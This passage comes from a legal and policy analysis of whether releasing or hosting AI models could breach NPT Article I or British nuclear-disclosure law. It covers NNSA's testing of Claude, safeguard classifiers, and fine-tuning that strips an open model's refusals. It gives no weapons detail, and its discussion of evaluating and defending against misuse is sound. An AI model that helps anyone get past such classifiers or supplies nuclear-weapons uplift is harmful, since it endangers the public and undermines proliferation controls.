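The NNSA staff who tested Claude are best placed to settle the question, but their findings remain secret. Anthropic's account includes the classifier's scores but no examples of NNSA's questions, no rating of Claude's answers, no comparison with what a physicist could find without Claude, and no list of the warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, is similarly cautious. On its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, it warns that publications on AI and the creation of nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and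 says it will release material only after experts have reviewed it.

Publishing a list of the questions a model answered correctly would show a foreign designer which answers to trust, much as the 1979 lawsuit confirmed that Morland had described the hydrogen bomb correctly. But the biology tests show that a developer can publish something less revealing. A rating from 0 to 4 by named categories of expert, with a sentence on what each grade means, would show the public roughly how much help the model gives without disclosing any of that help.

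Outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA found Claude useless to a weapons designer, or found it useful and judged the classifier an adequate safeguard. The classifier's existence does not settle the question, because a cautious company might build one in either case. Outsiders therefore cannot test Khlaaf's doubts or Anthropic's confidence, and the two organisations that hold the evidence have reasons to call the partnership a success. NNSA officials do know what they found, which could matter legally if "assist" in Article I depends on what a government knew.

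## Open-weight releases tested against Article I

NNSA tested Claude, a hosted model that Anthropic can correct or withdraw at any time. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has to find out before release what the model could help people do, including after someone has altered it.

### An American release and its risk tests

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. The altered versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release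 the models. The company had also filtered some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training text.

CFG points out that users can get past a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so testing an altered copy is the right method. Testing the model as shipped, with its refusals intact, would understate what a weapons laboratory could get from it. But OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments covered biology and hacking, not nuclear weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about Article I.

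Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Nobody has published a similar estimate for nuclear work.

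### American policy on open weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the rule. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used. The rule did not control open weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control.

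The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites among its reasons a Department of Homeland Security finding that advances in AI "may lower the barriers to entry for WMD development" for states as well as other groups. The US government is therefore on record as knowing of the general risk, though the example it gave concerned chemical and biological weapons.

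The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. It cited the burden on American companies and the offence to countries placed in a second tier.

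The government was much more active in 2026, mainly towards hosted models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which developers may give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two Claude models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. Lawyers have not settled whether answering a foreigner's question is an export at all, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

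The dispute over open weights began in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of training it on Claude's answers, which Moonshot denied, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Lawfare later counted more than 230 other organisations supporting it. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never sought a ban, but he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

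Officials sided with the letter, at least for American models. On 4 August they showed companies a testing framework that leaves out American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials might review open models later if their abilities jumped (2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*). The government had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Industry lobbying continues, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

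An American company can therefore publish weights without a federal licence or test, unless the weights contain something that another law protects, such as Restricted Data. The reported criteria for review do not include nuclear weapons.

### What an accuser would have to prove

A government accusing another of breaching the assistance clause would have to show that:

- one of the five nuclear-weapon states is responsible;
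- the act was that state's own;
- the act helped someone make or acquire nuclear weapons;
- the party that got the help was a non-nuclear-weapon state;
- officials knew enough about where the help was going.

No court or review conference has applied these elements to an AI model. The conclusions about the three scenarios below are inferences from the treaty's wording, the general rules on state responsibility and the earlier cases. They assume the knowledge standard, under which a state breaches Article I if it gives substantial help knowing that the help will go to a weapons programme. Under a purpose test, which would require the state to act in order to help the programme, nearly all of these releases would not breach Article I.

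The first element depends on where the developer is based. Mistral and Cohere both signed the July letter, but only Mistral could put its home country in breach of Article I, because France is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and Canada is not. Article I also binds China.

The fourth element requires more than the fact that scientists in every country can download an open-weight model. "Assist" implies that somebody was helped, so an accuser would need to show that a weapons programme actually used the model. Account records could prove this for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of such use. An open-weight release could therefore be more dangerous than a hosted one, and a violation could be harder to prove.

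### A company releases a model on its own

If an American company trains a model with its own money and publishes the weights without any official taking part, the release is not an act of the United States. It therefore does not breach Article I, even if the model later proves useful to a weapons laboratory abroad.

The decision by officials to leave open weights out of the testing framework was an act of the state, but it was not assistance under Article I, because it concerned a whole class of mostly harmless products. If a general decision not to regulate were assistance, a government would also be assisting every foreign weapons programme that used its universities' physics textbooks. Official praise for open models does not change this conclusion.

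More active government support for an open-weight release might make it count as the government's own. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. A safe harbour would still be general regulation, so it would not have this effect. If the government paid for a model under a contract that required the company to publish it, the contract would be an instruction, and the publication would count as the government's own.

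Officials may also discover after the release that a foreign weapons laboratory is running the model. They can do little about the copy it already has, but they could stop the company from giving the laboratory technical support. Deciding to let that support continue would be legally doubtful.

Hosting a model is as much a private act as releasing its weights, but the help continues from day to day and the company can cut it off. Suppose Anthropic reported that an account belonged to a weapons laboratory in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The June order showed that the US government can shut off a hosted model worldwide, so it could hardly claim to be powerless over one account. An intelligence agency might still want the account left open to read the laboratory's questions. The government would then be deliberately letting help reach a known weapons programme, and officials would have to argue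 that the answers were worthless or that watching the laboratory slowed the programme more than the answers helped it. If officials told the company to keep the account open, the case for a breach would be stronger, because the company would be continuing the service on the state's instruction.

### The government finds uplift and lets the release proceed

In the second scenario, NNSA tests a model before release and finds that it would save a government's weapons programme substantial work. Officials raise no objection, and the company publishes the weights.

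Testing the model helps nobody abroad, so the accuser has to rely on what officials did next. If they stayed silent, there was probably no breach, because Article I contains no general duty to prevent private help. If they issued a licence, that was an act of the state, which gives officials a reason to avoid formal approvals. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes a White House official as saying that the government does not approve companies' releases, but Conner describes the new arrangements as de facto licensing. If companies wait for informal approval before they release a model, an accuser could fairly treat that approval as a licence.

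The government could not always claim that it lacked the power to object. The June order cannot be used to impose compulsory licensing, but the Atomic Energy Act still lets the government ask a court to stop the publication of Restricted Data, as it did against *The Progressive*. A model that gave substantial help with weapon design might well reveal such data.

Officials would know what the model could do but not necessarily who would use it, as with the Iraqi papers in 2006. A finding of uplift reduces that uncertainty. American officials know that North Korea, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, is making nuclear weapons, and they have no reason to think its scientists could not obtain a published model. Under the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's test, they would arguably know that the release would help a weapons programme "in the ordinary course of events".

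The weak point in the case for a breach is linking the finding to a particular country's programme. North Korea has already tested nuclear weapons, so a model that saves a beginner two years might save North Korea nothing. A finding that the model helps "a state programme" is therefore too vague to prove knowledge. It would be close to proof if the finding was that the model would help a country with enrichment plants but no experienced designers, and officials knew of such a country and believed it was working on a bomb. A government that formally cleared the release on those facts would breach Article I.

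Under this reading, a government that never tests never acquires the knowledge that could put it in breach, which is a troubling result. The World Court's "should have known" standard in the Srebrenica case would cover some wilful ignorance, but the court applied it to the duty to prevent genocide, which has no counterpart in Article I. An interpreter might treat a deliberate refusal to investigate as knowledge. No authority under the NPT supports this, but the Vienna Convention's requirement that parties carry out treaties in good faith is an argument for it.

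If the model is hosted, officials can help the developer build a filter, as NNSA did with Anthropic, which is better than staying silent. A government that does this is working against proliferation, and a few answers slipping through the filter would not amount to knowing help. The case would become doubtful if the tests had also shown that a competent state team could regularly get past the filter and officials cleared the model anyway.

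Hosted models carry a different risk for governments that decide who may use them. CNBC's sources said in July 2026 that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. Whoever chooses the users is responsible for that choice, so if officials granted access to a weapons laboratory in Israel or India, the United States would be giving access to a known recipient. Conner could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

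### A state laboratory releases the model

When a state laboratory publishes a model's weights, the act is rarely hard to attribute to the state. Contractors run the American weapons laboratories, but a publication would still be attributable to the United States if the Energy Department had ordered or approved it. The CIA's manual and the Iraqi website are the nearest precedents.

Whether a release breaches Article I depends mainly on how the laboratory trained the model. Releasing a general science model trained on published papers is lawful for the same reason that publishing the papers was. At the other extreme, releasing a model trained on weapons-test data, which DeVolpi and colleagues wanted kept secret, would be a breach if a foreign weapons programme made substantial use of it. The laboratory would have known what the training data contained and must have expected that use.

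In the hard case between these, weapons scientists might train a model only on public text but grade its answers using what they knew from secret work. A foreign weapons designer who asked the model to choose between published accounts would then benefit from the scientists' judgment. Releasing such a model would be doubtful under Article I even before anyone had measured uplift.

Under the knowledge standard, a mistaken release, like that of the wrongly declassified report at Los Alamos, would not breach the clause, even though the laboratory could not recall the copies.

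If the laboratory instead offers the model as a hosted service, every answer is the state's own act. The laboratory can reduce the risk by checking who its users are and filtering the answers, and it would not be knowingly helping a foreign weapons scientist who got in under a false identity. But if it found out and kept answering, the breach would be clearer than in a private company's case, because the breach would not depend on whether Article I requires governments to stop others from helping.

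The starting points and the facts that would change them are as follows.

| Release | Starting point | What would make it doubtful | What would make it a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes weights | Lawful | Officials knowingly let the company support a foreign weapons laboratory | Officials order publication, knowing it will substantially help a weapons programme |
| Company offers a hosted model | Lawful | Officials learn that a weapons laboratory has an account and do nothing | Officials tell the company to keep giving that laboratory substantial help |
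| Government finds uplift, company publishes weights | Probably lawful if officials stay silent | Officials clear the release after a general finding of uplift | Officials clear it knowing that it will substantially help a programme under way |
| Government finds uplift, company offers a hosted model | Lawful if the filter works | Officials clear it after tests show that state users can defeat the filter | Officials grant access to a foreign weapons laboratory, knowing the model will help it |
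| State laboratory publishes weights | Lawful for a general science model | Weapons scientists corrected the model's answers | The laboratory used secret weapons data, or knew that the model would substantially help a programme under way |
| State laboratory offers a hosted model | Lawful with known users and a filter | The laboratory ignores warnings about its checks on users | The laboratory knowingly goes on helping a weapons programme |

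In the last column, "breach" assumes that a non-nuclear-weapon state's programme did use the model.

The two kinds of release differ mainly in timing. With open weights, compliance depends almost entirely on what officials knew on the day of publication, because they can decide little afterwards. With a hosted model, a government can lawfully allow the release and be in breach a year later, once it learns who is using the model. Screening lowers the danger but also produces records that could prove what the government knew.

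### "Published information is not a transfer"

Export-control practice is a government's best defence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which major exporters formed after India's 1974 test, coordinates rules on nuclear trade. It has 48 participating governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) includes all five nuclear-weapon states.

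The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group ask governments to control technology for listed equipment as strictly as the equipment itself. The controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", defined as information "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) repeats the public-domain exception and extends it to software. A defender of open-weight releases could argue that all five nuclear-weapon states have long treated publication as distinct from transfer, and that openly downloadable weights fit the definition.

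This is useful evidence of how the five think, but it does not settle what Article I means. The Group began as an effort to interpret Article III(2), on exports for peaceful purposes. Its participants follow the guidelines voluntarily, and many NPT parties do not belong to the Group, so the guidelines cannot be an agreement among all the parties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) notes that the Zangger Committee, an earlier body that interpreted the same article, also chose not to make its decisions legally binding.

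The exception also covers a different subject, since the Group defines "technology" as specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item on its lists. The lists cover items such as reactors, enrichment plants and machine tools, so a complete weapon design is not on them and needs no exception. The guidelines still call on governments to require authorisation for unlisted items that may be intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", a term that includes research and design.

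The defence is also partly circular. The exception covers information that someone "has made available", whereas Article I would be concerned with the act of making it available. A state laboratory that publishes a secret cannot defend itself by pointing out that the secret is now public. The defence is sound for a model that repeats what is already in libraries, but weaker for one that can work out things nobody has published, since publishing the weights does not mean that anyone has yet seen what they can produce.

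The exception protects open-weight models better than hosted ones. The Group's definition of technology includes "technical assistance", such as instruction, training and consulting services. A hosted model that guides an engineer through a problem looks much like a consultant, and its answers go to one customer, not to the public. The American export rule of January 2025 likewise controlled closed weights but not open ones. This distinction may make sense in trade law, where there must be a shipment or a customer to regulate, but it is a poor guide to Article I, because a weapons programme gets more lasting help from a copy of a model that nobody can switch off.

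### "The contribution is too small"

ComplexDiscovery traces a version of this defence to a 2023 Stanford policy brief, which argued that governments should consider only marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open release adds to what closed models and web search already make possible. On this approach, an American release adds little risk if an equally good Chinese model is already available or will be within months. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

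The argument that a release adds little when comparable models are already available works if a breach requires a significant contribution, which is the most reasonable reading of "assist". But it favours whoever releases second. If China can point to an American model and the United States to a Chinese one, each can publish a model slightly stronger than the last without any single release making a significant contribution. Article I has no exception for help that is available elsewhere, and help need not be essential to count. It would be fairer to compare what the particular weapons programme could do with the model to what it could do without any model of that generation.

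The defence is usually stronger for a hosted model, because a filter can remove most of the little help the model adds. The defence would fail if records showed that one laboratory had been getting useful answers for months.

### "Nobody was targeted"

The CIA supplied its manual to a chosen rebel group, whereas a company that publishes weights does not choose who receives them. This difference matters greatly if "assist" requires a purpose, and is also good evidence against any charge of encouragement. It matters less under the knowledge standard, because the clause forbids assisting "any" non-nuclear-weapon state, not just one the helper has picked out. Someone who leaves a box of parts in a public square, knowing that a particular bomb-maker will collect it, has helped the bomb-maker as surely as if he had delivered it.

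The defence is sound when officials have no such knowledge, as is probably true of most releases today. It is weakest for hosted models, because the service sends each answer to a particular account. The company may not know who is behind the account, but if it finds out and tells the government, neither can still claim that the help was addressed to the world at large.

### "Article IV favours exchange"

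General-purpose models help with reactor safety, medicine and teaching. Forbidding the release of any model with some value to a weapons scientist would defeat much of Article IV, especially for poorer countries that cannot train such models themselves. Countries without nuclear weapons would have good reason to object if the five nuclear-weapon states used non-proliferation as a pretext to keep the best models for themselves.

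Article IV is subject to Article I, so it mainly helps to resolve doubt about dual-use information. It supports release when the model is overwhelmingly useful for peaceful work and officials know of no weapons programme that it would substantially help. It gives much weaker support to a state that knows of such help and could easily have avoided it, for example by removing weapons material from the training text, as OpenAI did in part, or by offering the model as a screened service. Either step would preserve nearly all the peaceful benefit. Article IV doesn't support releasing a model fine-tuned for weapons work, because there is no peaceful exchange to protect.

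## British law on disclosing nuclear information, applied to an AI developer

A company that publishes a model on its own initiative does not breach Article I, which binds only states, but it may still commit a crime under domestic law. In Britain, three sets of rules could apply. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 restricts information about nuclear plant, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 punishes people who help others obtain nuclear weapons, and regulations made in 2004 cover uranium enrichment. They differ most in what a person must know for a disclosure to be a crime.

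The 2001 Act and the 2004 regulations also apply to what British companies do abroad. A developer incorporated in Britain, including a subsidiary of an American group, would still be subject to them if it uploaded its model from California.

### The 1946 Act and the meaning of "plant"

Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to pass on, without a minister's consent, any "document, drawing, photograph, plan, model or other information whatsoever" that the person knows describes a plant for producing or using atomic energy. The ban covers existing and proposed plants, including their purpose, method of operation and processes. "Model" here means a physical replica, but "other information whatsoever" is broad enough to cover a chatbot's answer and probably a file of weights.

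The offence applies to anyone, including people who have never worked for the government. Hansard (1946), the official record of Parliament, shows that this was deliberate. On 11 October 1946 several Labour MPs asked why the Official Secrets Act was not enough. John Wilmot, the minister of supply, replied that it covered only information from official sources, so anyone who learned about an atomic plant in another way could freely disclose what they knew. One of the MPs, Palmer, gave the example of a university scientist who sketches an idea for a new plant and shows it to a colleague in another field. Wilmot did not deny that the clause would cover the sketch. He said that such scientists should ask for consent, and would get it at once if the government wanted the plant built. Parliament therefore knew that it was covering ideas a private person had worked out alone, and an AI developer's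 model might produce similar ideas.

The Act has limits that help a developer. It covers a disclosure only if the person making it knows that the information describes a plant (the Act's words are "to his knowledge"). The requirement is there because Wilmot thought the government could not defend prosecuting people who had done wrong without knowing it, though he admitted that it carried a risk. Another MP, Shackleton, thought it made the clause ineffective, since anyone could publish sensitive information as long as he did not reveal that he knew what it implied.

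The minister also has to consent if satisfied that the information "is not of importance for purposes of defence". At an MP's request, Wilmot agreed to refuse consent only when information was reasonably likely to contribute to weapons of destruction. The Act does not include this promise, but its duty to consent still binds the ministers who have inherited his powers. The procedure suits a paper or a drawing better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything a model might describe. However, the minister can exempt whole classes of cases by order.

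Under the public-domain exception, repeating information is not an offence if someone has already made it available to the general public without breaching section 11. This applies even if the original publication broke another law. The exception would cover much of what a model learned from the open web, but not a plant design that the model worked out for itself.

Whether the Act covers a weapon depends on the word "plant", which includes "any machinery, equipment or appliance, whether affixed to land or not". Atomic energy means energy released from atomic nuclei by almost any process, including fission. A literal reading would therefore include a bomb, as an appliance for producing atomic energy. But people do not usually call a bomb a plant, and section 11 refers to processes "operated" in a plant. Wilmot told MPs that "the plant is the thing which is safeguarded", and he seems to have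 had factories and reactors in mind. British courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

The literal reading is slightly better, because the definition is deliberately wide and it would be odd to protect information about a bomb factory but not about the bomb itself. A prosecutor would still have a much easier case if the information concerned an enrichment plant or a reactor that makes plutonium. Enriching uranium releases no nuclear energy, but the Act treats any process "preparatory or ancillary" to producing atomic energy as part of producing it.

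The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a company can face an unlimited fine. If a company commits the offence, its directors are guilty too unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care to prevent it. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any prosecution under section 11.

### Helping someone else to build a bomb

Section 47 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to take part in developing or producing a nuclear weapon. Taking part includes doing anything that "facilitates" someone else's making of a weapon, or their development of the ability to produce or use one, while "knowing or having reason to believe" that the act has or will have that effect.

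Section 47 applies whether or not the information is secret. It has no public-domain exception, so someone who explained published physics papers to a person he knew was building a bomb could commit the offence. In this respect section 47 resembles the assistance clause of Article I more than it resembles the 1946 Act. It goes further than Article I in two ways. It binds private persons, much as Egypt wanted the treaty to do in 1967, and it covers help to anyone, including terrorists and the other four nuclear-weapon states.

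"Having reason to believe" covers a person who had the relevant facts but did not draw the obvious conclusion. But the accused must have had reason to believe that the act "has (or will have)" the effect of helping, so on these words, reason to believe that it might help is not enough.

Section 50 punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels or procures, or incites" a foreigner to do something abroad that section 47 would forbid a British person to do. It applies even if the foreigner's own law allows the act. A company that knowingly helped a warhead engineer in Pakistan could therefore be guilty even if the engineer was doing the job his government pays him to do.

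Section 50 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* covers anyone who gives the prohibited help from within Britain, and a separate subsection extends it to British persons elsewhere. The government's explanatory notes describe the offence more narrowly, as one that British persons commit outside the country, but a court would follow the section itself. It would probably also require the company to have intended to help and to have known the essential facts, as English courts generally do for accomplices. Section 50 therefore fits a company that gives technical support to a known weapons laboratory much better than one that publishes weights for everyone.

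Under section 48, the secretary of state may authorise an act that section 47 would otherwise prohibit, on whatever terms he or she thinks fit, and may later withdraw the authorisation. Section 50 has a similar exception. Britain needs this power for its own weapons scientists, but an AI company could also apply for authorisation. Authorisation would protect the company from prosecution, but it would be an official act, given after the company had presumably explained what its model could do. If ministers also knew of a foreign weapons programme that the model would substantially help, Britain itself could be in breach of Article I. A company that obtained authorisation by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement would commit a separate offence.

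If a company commits an offence under section 47 or 50, its managers are also guilty if they consented to it or if it was due to their neglect. Any prosecution in England and Wales needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government.

### Uranium enrichment and careless disclosure

Section 80 of the 2001 Act lets ministers ban the disclosure of uranium enrichment technology by regulation, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. They did so in the *Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004*. According to the government's *Explanatory Memorandum*, officials were not sure that existing law would always allow them to prosecute people who leaked this technology. They wanted to stop leaks to "rogue states" and cited earlier leaks from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from Germany to Iraq.

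The regulations forbid disclosure "to any person anywhere in the world" if the person disclosing intends to help someone enrich uranium, or is reckless about whether the disclosure might do so. They also cover help with making, adapting or testing enrichment equipment. A person is reckless if he recognised the risk, was indifferent to it, or "failed to give any thought" to it when it was obvious. Someone who considered the risk and honestly but mistakenly concluded that there was none is not reckless under this definition.

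The regulations treat software and information separately, and "information" expressly excludes software. This distinction is important for model weights. The regulations cover software only if it was specifically designed or adapted for use with enrichment equipment, or with equipment for making, adapting or testing enrichment equipment. They cover information about such equipment, including unbuilt designs, if the information would help with one of the forbidden activities.

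If weights count as software, a general-purpose model falls outside the regulations, even if it can answer detailed questions about enrichment, because nobody designed it for that use. If weights count as information, publishing them could be an offence to the extent that they contain useful enrichment knowledge. The regulations do not define software. Weights need a separate program to run them, which supports treating them as information, but a model behaves much more like a program than like a document. The uncertainty would help a defendant, but not a company that had fine-tuned a model to run centrifuges, because that model, if it counted as software, would be software adapted for enrichment equipment.

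The public-domain exception covers information but not software, so a company that republished someone else's centrifuge-control program could not plead that the program was already online. The exception is also stricter than the one in the 1946 Act, because it does not apply if the earlier publication was an offence, including under the law of the foreign country where it took place. A developer that scrapes the web cannot easily tell which pages began as leaks. The prosecution does not have to prove that information was secret unless the defence first produces evidence that it was public.

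The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety and security regulator, can authorise a company in Great Britain to disclose information, and a disclosure permitted by an export licence is also exempt. In 2004 officials expected very few applications, because only one company in Britain enriched uranium and few others held the technology. That could change if a capable AI model gave useful enrichment knowledge to companies that had never worked in the nuclear industry.

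The regulations also protect online intermediaries. An internet provider that only carries, temporarily stores or hosts enrichment information for its customers is not liable unless it deliberately collaborates in the crime or, in some circumstances, actually knows about it. A download site that stores another company's weights could rely on this protection until someone warned it. The developer of a hosted model would have a much weaker claim, because the model generates the answers rather than storing what a customer uploaded.

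### A company that found uplift and a company that never tested

Suppose two British companies publish the weights of equally capable general-purpose models. Before release, specialists working for one company found that its model substantially helped trained engineers with both enrichment and weapon design. The other company released its model without testing whether it could help with nuclear work.

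The test results make the 1946 Act a real risk for the company that ran them. If its specialists saw the model describe an enrichment plant in useful detail, the company knows that the weights can produce such a description. It could argue that a file of numbers does not "describe" anything until a user asks a question, or that the answers only repeated published work. The second argument would fail for any design the model had worked out itself, just as Palmer's scientist could not have relied on public sources for a new idea. A company that never tested its model has a good defence, because it does not know what the model describes. It would lose that defence only if prosecutors persuaded a court that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

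Section 47 is harder to apply to an open-weight release by either company. The tested company clearly had reason to believe its model could help a weapons programme. Whether it had reason to believe the release *will* help one depends on how specific the findings were. As under Article I, a finding that fitted a particular country with known nuclear ambitions would make a serious case, but a general finding of uplift probably would not, especially as the offence carries a life sentence. Prosecutors would also have to show that the release facilitated someone's work, which is as hard as under the treaty. The act does not say that the contribution must be significant, so it requires less help than the most plausible reading of Article I.

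A company that has not tested its model is in a stronger position under section 47, even though "reason to believe" does not require actual knowledge. It knows from other developers' warnings that models in general may pose nuclear risks, but not that its own model will help anyone. It can also argue that these risks are difficult to assess. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes meetings at which experts said it was hard to make progress on assessing them without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The experts suggested studying the security of nuclear facilities and materials instead. Section 79 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* covers that subject, making it an offence to recklessly disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site in Britain. A company that tested its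 model only for help with attacks on power stations would learn about its position under section 79 but almost nothing about its position under section 47.

The 2004 regulations are the most dangerous of the three for both companies, provided that weights count as information. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the disclosed information would help with enrichment and that the company was reckless about the risk, not that a foreign laboratory had used the model. The company that tested its model recognised a risk, which is enough for recklessness. The company that never tested would be reckless if the risk was obvious and the company had given it no thought. The risk might not be obvious for a small model, but it would be for one that its developer advertised as matching expert engineers.

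These rules give a company a reason to think about enrichment before release, but not necessarily to test for it. A company that honestly concluded, after careful thought, that there was no danger would not be reckless, even if a test would have proved it wrong. This is still better than Article I, which favours a government that never tests.

If the two companies offered their models as hosted services, prosecutors would not need to settle what weights are, because each answer is plainly information that the company sends to a user. But the company would not know about most answers, and the laws do not say how knowledge or recklessness applies to machine-written text that nobody at the company reads. The cases become much easier once the company learns who a user is. A company that kept answering weapons questions from a laboratory it had identified would risk prosecution under both sections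 47 and 50, and a test that had shown uplift would be strong evidence against it.

### How British law compares with Restricted Data

The 1946 Act is the British law closest to the American rule that nuclear information is secret whoever produced it. Both cover a private person's own ideas. The American rule explicitly covers weapon design, but under the British act a lawyer would have to argue that a bomb is an "appliance". The British act also entitles applicants to receive consent if disclosure would not affect defence.

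The biggest practical difference between British and American law is the effect of publication. In the United States, data can remain legally secret after it has appeared in print. Under the British act of 1946 and the regulations of 2004, lawful publication ends the restriction. A British developer that trained its model only on lawfully published text would therefore be in a better position than an American one if the model merely repeated that text. It would be no better off if the model combined public facts into something new, because the British exceptions protect only information that someone has already made public.

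Section 47 is stricter than the American law on Restricted Data in one respect, because it can punish help that involves no secret. Both laws use the words "reason to believe", but the American offence concerns injury to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation, while the British one concerns helping someone get a nuclear weapon. The British offence therefore fits proliferation better than the American one does, but fits espionage less well.

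### Prosecutions and official statements

The 2004 memorandum predicted that prosecutions under the regulations would be rare. Officials knew of only two prosecutions for unauthorised disclosure of enrichment technology in Germany and the Netherlands over the previous 30 years. The physicist Klaus Fuchs went to prison in 1950 under the Official Secrets Act for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. No court seems to have applied any of the three laws to an AI model.

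Recent official statements on AI have concentrated on other dangers. On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures against cyber attacks and out-of-control AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not adequately control the risks, they should "not release the system". He was giving general advice about AI, not interpreting the nuclear laws.

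The government's main source of expertise on advanced models is the AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023 and tests models before and after release. Its published work does not appear to include nuclear weapons. Its research agenda lists cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which covers two years of testing, lists cyber security, biology and chemistry but not nuclear science. However, according to the agenda, the Institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, so it may be doing secret nuclear work. If it is, British officials could already know something about uplift that bears on Article I, as NNSA's officials do.

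The Institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. The company that never tested could therefore also legally refuse to let the Institute test. On 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right of access among the gaps in British AI regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). It also listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity and the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The nuclear laws only partly fill the last gap, because a conviction after publication would not retrieve the weights.

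*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause becomes law and officials use it to test models for nuclear information, a company's decision not to look for such information would no longer keep the government from finding it.

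## French and Russian secrecy law and AI developers

British law can punish someone for disclosing an idea they worked out alone. Whether French or Russian law can do the same depends on when information becomes secret. Under secrecy by nature, information is secret because of its subject, even if no official has ever seen it, as with Restricted Data in the United States. Under secrecy by classification, it becomes secret only when an authorised official decides it should be. Secrecy by classification looks much safer for an AI developer, but it leaves the awkward case of a model that works out from public sources something an official classified years ago.

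### France: no secret without a classification

Until 1994, France had secrecy by nature, meaning that the Penal Code protected information that "must be kept secret" in the interest of national defence, whether or not an official had classified it. The file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2011* (2011), a ruling on defence secrecy by the country's constitutional court, reproduces the relevant articles. An outsider who published such information, or spread it further, faced five to ten years in prison. Anyone who gathered information to deliver to a foreign power faced life in prison if the combination could harm national defence, and this might have applied even if each piece was public.

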